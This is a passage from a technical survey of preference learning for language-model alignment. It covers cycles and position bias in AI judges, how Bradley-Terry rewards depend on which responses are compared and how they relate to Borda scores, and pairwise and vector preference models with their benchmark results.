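| GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet (last two close) | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B (first two close) | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 (all close) | 8.5% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

The larger figures count ties, so they include cases where A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C. Even a judge who follows Bradley-Terry perfectly would produce such cases. For example, if A, B and C have scores of 0.16, 0.08 and 0, the judge prefers A to B and B to C with probability 0.52 each, which count as ties, and A to C with probability 0.54, which counts as a win. The count without ties is closer to the meaning of "cycle" here, and it never exceeds 3%, compared with 25% for a judge who chooses at random.

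Much of the remaining non-transitivity seems to come from the order in which the judge reads the answers. In the group where all three models are close, GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts on all three pairs stayed the same when the order was swapped for 217 of the 805 instructions. Only one of those 217 was non-transitive. The other 588 instructions, where at least one verdict changed, accounted for 67 of the 68 non-transitive cases with ties, and 22 of the 23 without.

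Position bias may not have caused all of the 67 cases in 68. Close answers make a judge more sensitive to order and also make cycles more likely by chance, so order sensitivity and cycles would occur together even if neither caused the other. A direct comparison gives a better estimate of the bias's effect. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive cases when they averaged over both orders than when they showed each pair in one random order.

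GPT-3.5-Turbo shows why cycles are not a reliable measure of a judge's quality. The order of the answers affected at least one of its verdicts on more than 96% of instructions, yet it had few cycles after its verdicts were averaged over both orders. Xu and colleagues suspect that other fixed biases then decide the outcome, such as a preference for long answers, which creates no cycles if the judge always picks the longer one.

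They also measured how far the judges' preferences departed from Bradley-Terry, whether or not they were cyclic. For each pair in a triple, they predicted the preference probability by adding the log-odds of the other two pairs, then measured the divergence between that prediction and the judge's verdict. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo was about twice as far off as GPT-4-Turbo, although the two had similar numbers of cycles. This fits the earlier point that preferences can violate Bradley-Terry badly and still have a consistent order.

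Prompting did little to remove the cycles, and one prompt increased them. Giving GPT-4-Turbo a checklist of criteria left the strict count for the closest group at 23. Asking it to reason before its verdict made it less sensitive to order, with verdicts on 301 instructions now staying the same when the responses were swapped, but roughly doubled the strict count to 47, or 5.8% of instructions. The researchers' explanation is that reasoning leads the judge to use criteria that change from one comparison to the next. Those would be real cycles within a single judge, but the experiment does not test this explanation directly.

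*ELSPR* (2025) treats non-transitive verdicts as a defect and proposes removing them from the data used to train AI judges. Other research aims to preserve cycles because they carry information about what people prefer. Both can be right, because cycles caused by the order in which a judge reads the responses are worth removing, while those caused by conflicting tastes may be worth keeping. A developer who trains on AI feedback therefore has to know which kind the data contain.

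Averaging win rates over many instructions removes most cycles. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models with one another and found no cycle in the overall win rates among the 1,140 groups of three. When they used a single call to the judge for each comparison, with the answers in random order, a cycle did appear: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B. Even with careful averaging, the win rates did not quite fit the Bradley-Terry model. GPT-4-Turbo tied with GPT-4o, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so Bradley-Terry predicts that GPT-4-Turbo would also beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but the measured rate was 72%.

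Small discrepancies like this can reorder a leaderboard. The researchers ranked the models 20 times, using each model in turn as the baseline, and only 20% of the models kept the same position. Some of that instability is probably sampling error, since a win rate measured on 805 instructions has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and Qwen1.5-72B and Claude 3 Sonnet were less than one point apart on the public leaderboard. The researchers then compared every model with every other and fitted a Bradley-Terry score to the results. With a correction for answer length, this raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers, from 95.0% to 96.4%. A single score per model therefore summarised the results well, even though the judge was not fully transitive on single instructions.

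These judges date from 2023, and much stronger ones have replaced them. It is hard to guess from this comparison whether newer judges have fewer cycles, because the stronger of the two had fewer non-transitive cases when ties were counted but no clear advantage when they were not.

### Counts from preference data

If one answer beats all the others (a Condorcet winner), the Nash policy gives that answer, so a cycle among mediocre answers hardly matters for training. The rate that matters is how often there is no Condorcet winner. For *Inference-Time Nash Alignment*, Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang (2026) sampled sets of 64 responses from a version of Llama 3 and had a learned pairwise preference model compare every pair in each set. They report in an appendix that in 73.8% of the sets, the response with the highest Borda score also beat each of the other 63.

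At most 26.2% of the sets therefore lack a Condorcet winner, and the true share could be lower because a Condorcet winner need not have the highest Borda score. If the preference model's choices were random, almost no set of 64 would have a winner, so the model is much more consistent than chance about which response is best. Still, a quarter of all sets would be a substantial share if the figure reflected human preferences.

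If no response appears to beat all 63 rivals, people's preferences may still not be cyclic. The comparisons come from a network's estimates, and errors in them can hide a real winner when several rivals are nearly as good. Suppose the best response truly beats each of its five closest rivals with probability 0.52, and the network's estimates are typically off by 0.03, independently for each pair. The best response would then appear to lose to at least one of the five about three times in four, and the set would seem to have no winner unless one of those rivals appeared to beat everything else. A network trained on sparse comparisons may also miss cycles that people's preferences really contain.

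Two other studies of preference data give indirect evidence of cycles but do not measure how often they occur. The loss of agreement that Dong and colleagues measured reflects both cycles and consistent rankings that do not fit Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues added a cyclic component to an ordinary score and improved results on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 1.23% in one test with a small model. The added component can also correct for log-odds that are not additive, so the gain shows only that the extra flexibility was useful.

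Answering this question directly would require people to compare the top few responses in sets like those of Hosseini and colleagues, enough times to rule out chance. For three responses and a cycle as strong as the one in the three-judge example, this would take about 240 judgments per prompt.

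## What does a Bradley-Terry reward learn when its assumptions fail?

Fitting a Bradley-Terry reward produces scores even when the judges' preferences don't follow the model, and the misfit can't be detected from the scores alone. In an idealised case, we know exactly what the scores measure: a response's score depends on its average win rate against the other responses in the training data. The reward therefore depends on which responses are compared, and this causes most of the failures described below.

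### The average win rate

Take a single prompt, and suppose the developer draws both responses in every comparison independently from one distribution, where response y has probability q(y). Suppose also that there are unlimited comparisons and that the reward model can give each response any score at all. Up to a constant factor, the average training loss is

L(r) = −Σ_y Σ_z q(y) q(z) P(y ≻ z) log σ(r(y) − r(z)).

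Its derivative with respect to a single score r(y) is

∂L/∂r(y) = q(y) Σ_z q(z) [σ(r(y) − r(z)) − P(y ≻ z)].

At the minimum this derivative is zero, so every response that the developer might draw satisfies

Σ_z q(z) σ(r(y) − r(z)) = Σ_z q(z) P(y ≻ z).

The right-hand side is y's true probability of beating a random draw, which is its Borda score (a response that meets itself counts as a tie). The left-hand side is the reward model's prediction of that probability. Munos and colleagues prove this identity for any preference function, cyclic or not. A fitted reward can therefore mispredict every pair of responses and still match each response's average win probability exactly.

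The ranking follows because, for a fixed set of scores, the predicted average win rate is the same increasing function of r(y) for every response. A response with a higher Borda score must therefore have a higher reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity back to Zermelo's 1929 paper. Zermelo and several later authors assumed that Bradley-Terry had generated the preferences, but the proof doesn't need that assumption. It does need a set of finite scores that minimises the loss, and such a set may not exist when some preferences are near-certain.

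DPO has the same property, because its loss is the same function with τ log(π(y|x)/μ(y|x)) in place of the score. If the policy is flexible enough, the higher a response's Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model.

### The choice of comparisons

In the three-judge cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. If the developer samples the three responses equally often, each has a Borda score of one half, so the best-fitting rewards are all equal. Training on equal rewards leaves the starting model unchanged.

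Now suppose half of the draws are A and a quarter each are B and C. The judges' preferences have not changed, but the rewards do:

| Response | Share of draws | Borda score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0 |
| B | 1/4 | 0.458 | −0.17 |
| C | 1/4 | 0.542 | +0.17 |

C ranks first only because it beats A and the developer sampled A more often. The reward also implies that 58% of judges prefer C to B, although two thirds actually prefer B to C.

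The KL penalty can magnify a gap as small as 0.17. If the starting model writes the three responses in the proportions above and τ is 0.1, the optimal policy writes C about 71% of the time, A 27% and B 2%. A model that always wrote B, the response with the lowest reward, would beat this policy in 57% of comparisons.

Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence on sampling occurs whenever Bradley-Terry fails to fit. If the best reward for one sampling distribution gets even one pair's probability wrong, some other distribution over the same responses produces different reward gaps. To see why, suppose the reward gives the wrong probability for y against y', and we then draw y' more often. The error now has more weight in y's average win probability, so the predicted average no longer matches the true one, and the scores must change.

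A pairwise preference model with enough capacity and data avoids this problem because its best prediction for each pair is the true P(y ≻ y'), however often the pair is sampled. With limited data, sampling still matters, as Munos and colleagues acknowledge, because a network's estimates are worse for pairs with fewer training examples.

Leaving out a pair can be worse than sampling pairs unevenly. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that when preferences form a cycle, the missing pair determines which answer gets the highest reward. If judges never compare A with C, reward gaps of 0.69 between A and B and between B and C fit the recorded preferences perfectly, but they imply that 80% of judges prefer A to C, when only a third do. Leaving out A against B would instead give B the highest reward, and leaving out B against C would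 give it to C.

When a dataset pairs responses this selectively, the identity still holds for each response against the opponents it was compared with. But the ranking by win rate no longer follows, because a mediocre response compared only with weak opponents can win most of its comparisons and still deserve a low score.

### Weak rivals and near-copies

Sampling matters even when one response beats all the others. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and the other three rank them blue, red, green. Blue is the Condorcet winner because three of the five prefer it to each alternative, but red wins 7 pairwise votes in total, compared with 6 for blue and 2 for green.

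With equal sampling, a Bradley-Terry reward puts red about 0.3 above blue, which implies that 58% of people prefer red to blue, when only 40% do. Red scores higher because everyone prefers it to green, while only 60% prefer blue to green. By Borda score, red ranks first if green makes up more than a fifth of the draws, and blue ranks first if green makes up less. The ranking of red and blue therefore depends on how often the developer includes green, even though nobody likes green best.

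Language models easily produce this situation because they tend to write a few substantive answers in many wordings. One answer may appear ten times in a sample and another once. Voting theorists call near-identical candidates clones. The cycle with A drawn half the time gives the same Borda scores as a sample of B, C and two clones of A, with each of the four drawn a quarter of the time. The extra clone of A raises C's score and lowers B's.

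Halpern and colleagues describe a test for this, due to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang. When a developer adds a near-copy of a response, the copy and the original should get almost the same reward, and the rewards of all other responses should barely move. Standard Bradley-Terry training fails the test. The proposed repair gives each response a weight w(y), equal to the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to y than to any other response in the sample. Training then minimises

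−Σ w(y) w(y') P(y ≻ y') log σ(r(y) − r(y')) + (λ/2) Σ w(y) r(y)²,

where the second term keeps the scores from growing without limit. Two copies of A split one region between them, so together they count about as much as a single A would.

This works if preferences change smoothly across the embedding space. But an embedding can put "this drug is safe in pregnancy" close to "this drug is not safe in pregnancy", where this assumption fails badly. The weights also replace one sampling distribution with another. Weighting answers by how much of the embedding space they cover may well be better than weighting them by how often a model writes them, but the developer still chooses the weighting, and the rewards still depend on that choice.

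### Majority labels

Many developers collect several votes on a pair and keep only the majority's choice because they consider the minority votes noise. This changes what the reward learns. Every preference probability above one half becomes 1 and every one below it becomes 0, so a response's average win rate becomes the share of rivals it beats by majority. Halpern and colleagues identify ranking by this share as the Copeland rule, which ranks candidates by the number of head-to-head contests they win.

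In the colour example, majority labels put blue first with two wins, red second with one and green last. The Copeland rule puts any Condorcet winner first if the developer samples all responses equally. However, it counts a 51% majority the same as a unanimous one. Majority labels also make uneven sampling matter more on a cycle. When the developer draws A half the time, they increase the gap between C and A from 0.17 to 0.53.

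Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works so well in practice when it violates almost all the basic axioms of social choice theory. Part of their answer, as Dong and colleagues summarise it, is that when a single evaluator labels each comparison, RLHF satisfies Condorcet consistency (a Condorcet winner gets the top reward) and pairwise majority consistency (if the majority preferences form a ranking, the rewards follow it).

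When each pair has only one label, the "majority" is whatever the one evaluator picked, which makes the result less surprising and also less reassuring. Suppose a developer asks one randomly chosen person about each pair of colours. Blue wins both of its recorded contests with probability 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, and red wins both of its contests with probability 0.4 × 1, or 40%. In the other 24% of cases, the records form a cycle. A reward that respects the recorded votes is therefore slightly more likely to rank red as the clear winner than blue, although a majority of the population prefers blue to each of the other colours. Averaged over many such samples, each colour's number of recorded wins is again its Borda count.

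### Networks that cannot score every response freely

The analysis so far assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. A real network computes scores from shared parameters, so a change that raises one score also changes others. This can produce odd results even when judges agree completely.

Suppose the network can use only the length of an answer, measured in units of 20 words, and the score is θ times the length. Answer A is one unit long. Answer B is A plus an irrelevant sentence and is two units long. Answer C is a full explanation and is eleven units long. Every judge ranks C first, A second and B last. If each pair appears equally often, the loss is lowest at θ ≈ 0.36. The reward therefore puts B above A and implies that 59% of judges prefer B to A, when none do. This happens because the longer answer wins the two comparisons where the lengths differ most, and these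 outweigh the one comparison where a slightly shorter answer wins.

That network lacks the information to get all three pairs right. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, found a more troubling failure. They assume that each judge's ranking comes from a linear function of the same features the reward model uses. When all judges agree on a pair, any one judge's function ranks it correctly, so a suitable reward exists. Minimising the loss can still select a linear reward that ranks the unanimously rejected response above the preferred one. Their result covers a broad family of loss functions, including the Bradley-Terry loss. They also note that no linear reward rule can reproduce the Borda ranking in general, so a linear reward model may not reach the ranking that the Borda theorem describes.

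It is unclear how much this matters for large reward models, whose developers usually train the features along with the final layer. According to Halpern and colleagues, *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) extends the failure to richer families of reward functions. The paper treats a small set of principles, such as helpfulness and low toxicity, as the voters. In that setting, the reward may favour a response that is worse by every principle. Dong and colleagues credit the same paper with a repair, which is to reweight the comparisons in the Bradley-Terry loss. These proofs show that the failure can occur, but not how often it occurs in trained reward models.

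### Near-certain preferences

The KL penalty is supposed to keep the trained policy close to the starting model, but it loses its grip as preferences approach certainty. Suppose judges prefer y to y' with probability p, and Bradley-Terry holds. Combining the model with the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y)/π*(y') = μ(y)/μ(y') · (p/(1 − p))^(1/τ).

If the starting model is equally likely to write either response, the penalty makes the trained policy's odds equal to the judges' odds raised to a power, as follows.

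| Judges who prefer y | Reward gap | Policy's odds at τ = 1 | Policy's odds at τ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 1.5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 9 to 1 | 1.6 to 1 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 99 to 1 | 2.5 to 1 |
| 99.99% | 9.21 | 9,999 to 1 | 6.3 to 1 |
| 100% | no finite value | never writes y' | never writes y' |

When y is preferred to y' 100% of the time, no finite reward gap minimises the loss, because a wider gap always gives a lower loss. The policy therefore gives y' zero probability, however large the penalty weight τ is.

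True unanimity is probably rare, but apparent unanimity is common in datasets. A pair with one label has a recorded preference of 100% even if 40% of people would have disagreed, and majority labels have the same effect. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* credits Azar and colleagues (2023) with observing that DPO overfits in this situation. The DPO loss on a single record keeps falling as the rejected response's probability goes to zero. A larger τ makes the loss flatten sooner, but the loss still never stops falling. The same survey explains that DPO enforces its KL constraint only at the optimum, not during training, so little restrains the policy when the optimum is at infinity.

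Reward-model RLHF has this problem too, but less severely. Its reward network shares parameters across thousands of prompts and trains for a limited time, which keeps the reward gaps finite, and PPO then subtracts an explicit penalty at each step. Training on win probabilities avoids the problem more directly. Win probabilities can't exceed 1, so under the same penalty and against a fixed opponent, the optimal policy changes the odds between two responses by at most a factor of e^(1/τ). Azar and colleagues' alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), builds on this.

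### A correct score with a misleading average

Averaging rewards can cause problems even when the reward model is perfect. In the earlier example from Munos and colleagues, a policy that had to write A twice as often as B earned a higher average reward than C but narrowly lost to it. A KL penalty can have a similar effect to that constraint. Suppose the policy first chooses how often to write C, then how to divide the remaining probability between A and B. If the starting model divides it two to one and the penalty on the second choice is heavy, the trained policy will keep nearly the same ratio.

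The loss can also be much larger. Suppose a model can open its answer with a joke, but can't tell in advance whether the joke will work. The answer scores 10 if the joke works, which happens one time in ten, and 0 if it doesn't. A plain answer always scores 0.9. The average reward is 1.0 with jokes and 0.9 without, so training on the reward favours jokes, even though judges prefer the plain answer 64% of the time.

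The two criteria can give different results because a score can keep growing while a win counts only once. Raising a successful joke's score from 5 to 10 adds half a point to the average reward but hardly changes how often it wins. A Bradley-Terry gap measures how consistently judges pick one response over another, not how much more they enjoy it. Nearly everyone may pick a response that is only slightly better if the difference is obvious, such as a corrected typo. A large gap therefore doesn't show that an answer is brilliant and ought to count for more than a narrow win.

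### When the ranking is enough

Some uses of a reward depend only on how it ranks responses. For example, if a developer samples 16 answers from a model and returns the one with the highest score, any increasing transformation of the scores would give the same result. Based on this, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that reward models should aim to rank pairs correctly (order consistency), and that methods that choose among samples don't need calibrated probabilities. It also proves that a model that agrees with the annotations almost all the time will, with high probability, mostly agree with the true reward.

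The Borda theorem supports this defence for a large class of preferences that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. Suppose the preferences fit a model with some other increasing link function in place of the logistic one. A response with a higher true score is then more likely to beat any given opponent, so it has a higher Borda score under any sampling distribution, and an unrestricted Bradley-Terry reward ranks it higher. For example, the reward ranks responses correctly in the earlier population where half the judges click at random.

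The defence assumes that there is a true reward to recover, so it does not apply when preferences are cyclic. It also does not fully cover standard RLHF, because KL-penalised training depends on the size of the gaps between scores as well as their order. Doubling every score, for example, has the same effect as halving τ.

When the Borda ranking disagrees with the majority, it may be the better one to follow. Maura-Rivero and colleagues call the preference for red counterintuitive, but nobody in their example ranks red last, while two people in five rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broad acceptability over the strong support of a narrower majority. Broad acceptability is a reasonable aim for a product that gives everyone the same answer. The standard criticism is that Borda rewards bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others hate.

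When the comparisons come from the starting model, a response's Borda score is the probability that it beats the starting model's answer. Developers often report this number, but it stops being the relevant one as training goes on, because the policy's answers change and a response that beats the old ones may not beat the new ones. Munos and colleagues argue that each new round of data collection therefore requires relearning the reward from scratch, whereas a pairwise preference model can build on what it has already learned.

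Relearning the reward can fix the colour example. If the initial model names each colour a third of the time, the first reward favours red, and training on it with τ = 1 cuts green to 11% of answers. That is below the one-fifth threshold, so a reward fitted to fresh samples from the trained model ranks blue first.

On the cycle, each reward refitted to fresh samples favours a different response from the last. The first reward, fitted to samples in which A made up half the draws, produces a policy that writes C 71% of the time. In fresh samples from that policy, B has the highest Borda score because B beats C. At τ = 0.1, a policy trained on the new reward writes B about 80% of the time. The next reward favours A, and the one after that favours C again.

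## How is a pairwise preference model built?

An accurate pairwise preference model predicts the same result for B against C after every round of training, whereas a refitted reward's prediction can change. In the simplest design, a language model is given both responses together and predicts which one a judge would pick. Newer designs convert each response separately into a few numbers and compare them with a fixed formula, which takes much less computation when there are many responses.

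### Reading both responses together

Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that already knows how to compare answers when asked, and then training it on human choices. For summaries, their prompt presents a text and two candidate summaries and asks for a 1 or a 2. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, explain that the number the network assigns to one chosen token then serves as the log-odds that the first summary is better. Other versions add a small classifier to the end of the network. The loss for each record is

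−log P(y_w ≻ y_l|x).

The model is trained with the same cross-entropy loss as a reward model. If 73 of 100 judges pick the short answer about the sky, the average loss for that pair is lowest when the network predicts a probability of 0.73 for that choice, whatever it predicts for other pairs.

The order of the two responses in the input affects the network's output. A language model reads from left to right, so it processes the second response with the first as context, but not the reverse. Suppose it gives A a 0.70 chance of winning when A comes first, and B a 0.45 chance when B comes first. These probabilities add up to 1.15, but they should add up to 1 because exactly one response must win. The preference game requires P(y ≻ y') + P(y' ≻ y) = 1. Otherwise, the payoffs don't have a constant sum, and two identical policies could each appear to beat the other.

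Averaging over both orders fixes the sum. If g(y, y') is the network's output with y listed first, the corrected probability is

P(y ≻ y') = ½ [g(y, y') + 1 − g(y', y)].

In the example, A gets (0.70 + 0.55)/2 = 0.625 and B gets 0.375. A response compared with itself always gets 0.5. Developers also shuffle the order of responses in the training data so that the network doesn't learn that the first one usually wins. Zhang and colleagues say the outputs remain highly asymmetric even after shuffling, but they don't measure by how much. Averaging makes the outputs consistent, but it can't recover information that the network didn't use. If a network always picks the first response, every pair averages to 0.5, regardless of which response is better.

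The larger problem is the amount of computation. K responses make K(K − 1)/2 pairs, and each pair needs its own pass through the network, which has to process both responses. Comparing every pair in a set of 64 takes 2,016 passes, or 4,032 if each pair is run in both orders. The number of passes grows quadratically, which matters when a developer wants to rank many candidates or estimate how often each sample beats all the others. Some uses need far fewer comparisons. For example, the training method of Munos and colleagues draws one response from each of two policies and compares only those.

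In return, this design can represent any pattern of preferences, and the network can compare the two answers directly. If two solutions to a maths problem diverge at the third step, the network can focus its comparison on that step.

### Giving each response a vector

The General Preference Model (GPM) of Zhang and colleagues reads one response at a time, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector instead of a single score. In the smallest version, which has the same form as the earlier two-number formula for game players, each response has two coordinates, v = (a, b), and the log-odds that y beats y' are

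v × v' = a·b' − b·a'.

The product is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping the responses flips its sign. The two probabilities therefore add up to one without averaging.

A cycle needs only three vectors of length one, spaced 120 degrees apart:

- A = (1, 0)
- B = (−0.5, 0.866)
- C = (−0.5, −0.866)

For A against B, the product is 1 × 0.866 − 0 × (−0.5) = 0.866. For B against C it is 0.433 + 0.433 = 0.866, and for C against A it is also 0.866. Each response therefore beats the next with probability σ(0.866), or about 0.70. Multiplying the products by 0.8 lowers the probability to 2/3, as in the three-judge example.

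For vectors of length one, the product is the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, so it is positive for any anticlockwise turn of less than 180 degrees. Three responses whose vectors are 120 degrees apart can therefore form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Bradley-Terry is the special case in which every vector has the form (r, 1), because the product is then r − r'. These vectors all end on a straight line to one side of the origin, so they cannot form such a cycle.

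Larger versions use several pairs of coordinates and add up the products. The network also computes a weight for each pair from the prompt, so one kind of disagreement can count more on some prompts than on others. Zhang and colleagues train the whole model with the cross-entropy loss, after scaling each vector to length one and dividing the log-odds by 0.1.

Comparing 64 responses with one another takes 64 passes through the network. The 2,016 pairs must still be compared, but each comparison takes only a handful of multiplications, so the compute-heavy part of the work grows linearly with K, the number of responses. This design limits what the model can represent. An exact description of the preferences among 64 responses can take up to 64 numbers per response, and Zhang and colleagues tested between two and eight. The network also has to summarise each response without using the response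 it will be compared with as input.

### Adding an ordinary score

Two coordinates can represent a cycle or a ranking, but not a cycle of three responses plus a fourth response, D, that beats all three. D beats exactly the responses whose vectors lie within 180 degrees anticlockwise of its own, and the vectors of a cycle surround the origin, so they cannot all fall within that range. Four coordinates can represent this case, because one pair can represent the cycle and the other can rank D above the other three.

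Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed number of coordinates, some preference cycles prevent the model from also representing a dominant response. The cycle in their proof is a poor example because it uses the same vectors in every pair of coordinates, when one pair could represent the same preferences and leave the others free. But a cycle complicated enough to need every coordinate can rule out a dominant response if the model must reproduce the cycle's probabilities exactly.

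Their solution is to give each response an ordinary score as well as a vector:

log-odds(y over y') = r(y) − r(y') + v × v'.

If D has a score of 3, the others have 0 and the product never exceeds 0.8, then D beats each of the others with probability at least 0.90, regardless of any cycles among them. The model still needs one pass per response.

The formula rests on a theorem from game theory that splits any table of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. A response's transitive score is its average log-odds against the population of responses. The cyclic part is whatever remains after subtracting the difference in scores, and it averages to zero for every response. Applied to the earlier ranking in which A beats B with probability 0.60, B beats C with 0.60 and A beats C with 0.55, this gives scores of 0.202, 0 and −0.202:

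| Pair | Log-odds | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| B over C | 0.405 | 0.202 | 0.203 |
| C over A | −0.201 | −0.404 | 0.203 |

In the cyclic part, each response leads the next by the same amount, as in rock-paper-scissors. But these preferences contain no cycle, since A beats B and C, and B beats C. The "cyclic part" therefore measures any departure from additive log-odds, not only cycles.

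The split also depends on how often each response occurs. In the three-judge example, if all three responses are equally common, their scores are equal and the preferences are entirely cyclic. If A makes up half of the population and B and C a quarter each, the average log-odds put C 0.17 above A and B 0.17 below it. A Bradley-Terry reward model trained on that sample learns about the same scores. Changing the frequencies therefore changes the part labelled "transitive" without changing the preference model's predicted probabilities.

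Training does not enforce the split between the score and the vector. Huang and colleagues fit both together with the cross-entropy loss, which depends only on their sum, so part of a ranking can move from one to the other without changing the loss. They rely on the vectors averaging to zero, which would make the product purely cyclic. When they checked a trained model, the average was about (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length one.

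A little algebra shows what goes wrong. If m is the average vector and u = v − m, then

v × v' = u × u' + (u × m − u' × m).

The bracket is a difference between two scores, so the supposedly cyclic part also contains a ranking. A developer who needs to separate the ranking from the cyclic part could subtract the average vector for each prompt after training and add u × m to the score. Together, these changes would leave the predictions the same.

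### Accuracy on ordinary benchmarks

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models and GPMs on about 80,000 Skywork comparisons, starting from Gemma-2B or Llama-3.1-8B. They tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark in which a model identifies the better of two answers. Huang and colleagues later trained both kinds of model again, along with their own, and added RewardBench 2, which offers four answers per question in most categories. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

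| Model and numbers per response | RewardBench, 2B, original | RewardBench, 2B, rerun | RewardBench, 8B, original | RewardBench, 8B, rerun | RewardBench 2, 2B | RewardBench 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry (1) | 74.85 | 79.76 | 90.56 | 90.46 | 55.93 | 70.10 |
| GPM (2) | 80.33 | 80.99 | 91.37 | 91.14 | 55.32 | 70.08 |
| GPM (4) | 80.43 | 80.79 | 91.60 | 91.08 | 56.40 | 69.69 |
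| Score plus vector (2+1) | – | 82.20 | – | 91.84 | 57.63 | 70.95 |
| Score plus vector (4+1) | – | 81.78 | – | 91.99 | 57.12 | 70.67 |

The GPM's headline gain is 7.44 points, for the small model with six coordinates. Most of that gain seems to come from a weak baseline. In the rerun, the Bradley-Terry reward scored nearly five points higher than it had originally, and the two-coordinate GPM's lead over it fell from 5.5 points to 1.2. This is possibly because Huang and colleagues divided every model's log-odds by 0.1 during training, including Bradley-Terry's, while Zhang and colleagues list that setting only for the GPM. On RewardBench 2, the GPM scores about the same as Bradley-Terry.

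The score-plus-vector model beats Bradley-Terry in every column where it appears, by 0.6 to 2.4 points. The gain is consistent but small, and other design choices matter about as much. In one 8B version, removing the unit-length constraint on the vectors raised the RewardBench 2 average from 70.67 to 71.25, which is most of the best 8B gain over Bradley-Terry. Huang and colleagues also emphasise their lead on questions with several equally good answers. For the 8B model, the scores are 74.51% and 73.53%. These percentages fit a set of 102 questions, so the difference is one question.

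These gains also probably don't come from modeling cycles. RewardBench mostly has one pair of responses per prompt, and RewardBench 2 marks answers as right or wrong, so a model that gives each response a single accurate score could get everything right on either benchmark. The richer models may be easier to train, or their extra outputs may help the network use information it already encodes. Neither team trained a model that reads both responses together, so the comparisons don't show what is lost by reading them separately.

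### Accuracy on constructed cycles

To test whether models can learn cyclic preferences, Zhang and colleagues built cycles from UltraFeedback, a dataset of answers with separate ratings for instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for three answers where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another and C beats A on a third, and labelled each pair by the quality that completed the cycle. Across four such datasets, the GPM correctly predicted 100% of the preferences, while Bradley-Terry reward models predicted between 50.0% and 62.9%.

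The paper describes the Bradley-Terry result as random guessing, but that fits only the dataset where the model scored 50.0%. The other three results are close to 66.7%, which is the best possible score because any strict ranking of three responses in a cycle gets either one or two of the three pairs right.

The GPM's perfect accuracy is also little evidence that the network can predict a cycle on a new prompt. The datasets had between 216 and 363 examples, and the researchers trained on them 50 times. They then measured accuracy on the training dataset, though with different comparison pairs. The result does confirm that a trained network can store cycles, as the mathematics implies.

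Huang and colleagues added a fourth answer that beats the other three on every selected quality. Each prompt then has six pairs, three involving the dominant answer and three forming the cycle. Accuracy first rose from 50% to about 75%, the level expected from a model that is right on every pair with the dominant answer and at chance on the cycle. Models that could represent the cycle then improved towards 100%. The score-plus-vector model learned the dominant answer faster than a four-coordinate GPM and finished with higher accuracy. The two-coordinate GPM failed to learn the cycle, as expected from its geometry.

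### Does the choice of training comparisons still matter?

Munos and colleagues claim that a preference model, unlike a reward model, essentially does not depend on the distribution of its training responses. This is correct with unlimited data and a network that can represent any function, but only for pairs that can occur in the data. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions for other pairs, and the predictions still depend on who the judges are.

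A finite network cannot distinguish between all responses. Suppose judges prefer A to C with probability 0.9 and B to C with probability 0.5, but the network cannot distinguish A from B. Its best prediction for both comparisons is then an average weighted by how often each one appears. The prediction is 0.8 if A appears against C three times as often as B does, and 0.6 if the proportions are reversed. Bradley-Terry's dependence on sampling is a severe case of the same problem, because its scores cannot represent most patterns of preference and fitting them means trading accuracy on some pairs for accuracy on others. A more flexible model reduces this problem but does not eliminate it.

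Finite data cause more trouble, especially once the policy changes. Suppose 1% of the starting model's answers are in an unusual style, and a developer collects 80,000 comparisons between pairs of its answers. Only about eight will compare two answers in that style. If training then raises the style's share to 90%, 81% of comparisons between two of the policy's answers will be of this kind, for which the preference model had almost no training data.

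A reward model has an advantage here because all of the roughly 1,600 comparisons that include at least one answer in the unusual style help to fit that style's score. The model then compares two such answers by subtracting one score from the other. That prediction may be wrong if the log-odds aren't additive, but it uses far more data. The GPM has some of the same advantage, because every comparison that includes a response helps to fit that response's vector. Munos and colleagues partly concede the problem, since one reason they give for the KL penalty is that the preference model is more accurate near the reference policy.

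When judges are nearly indifferent and each pair has one label, chance produces false preference cycles. A flexible pairwise model can also memorise these cycles, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward cannot fit them and averages over them. Extra coordinates don't guarantee better predictions. Zhang and colleagues' small GPM scored 82.29% on RewardBench with six coordinates and 81.00% with eight.

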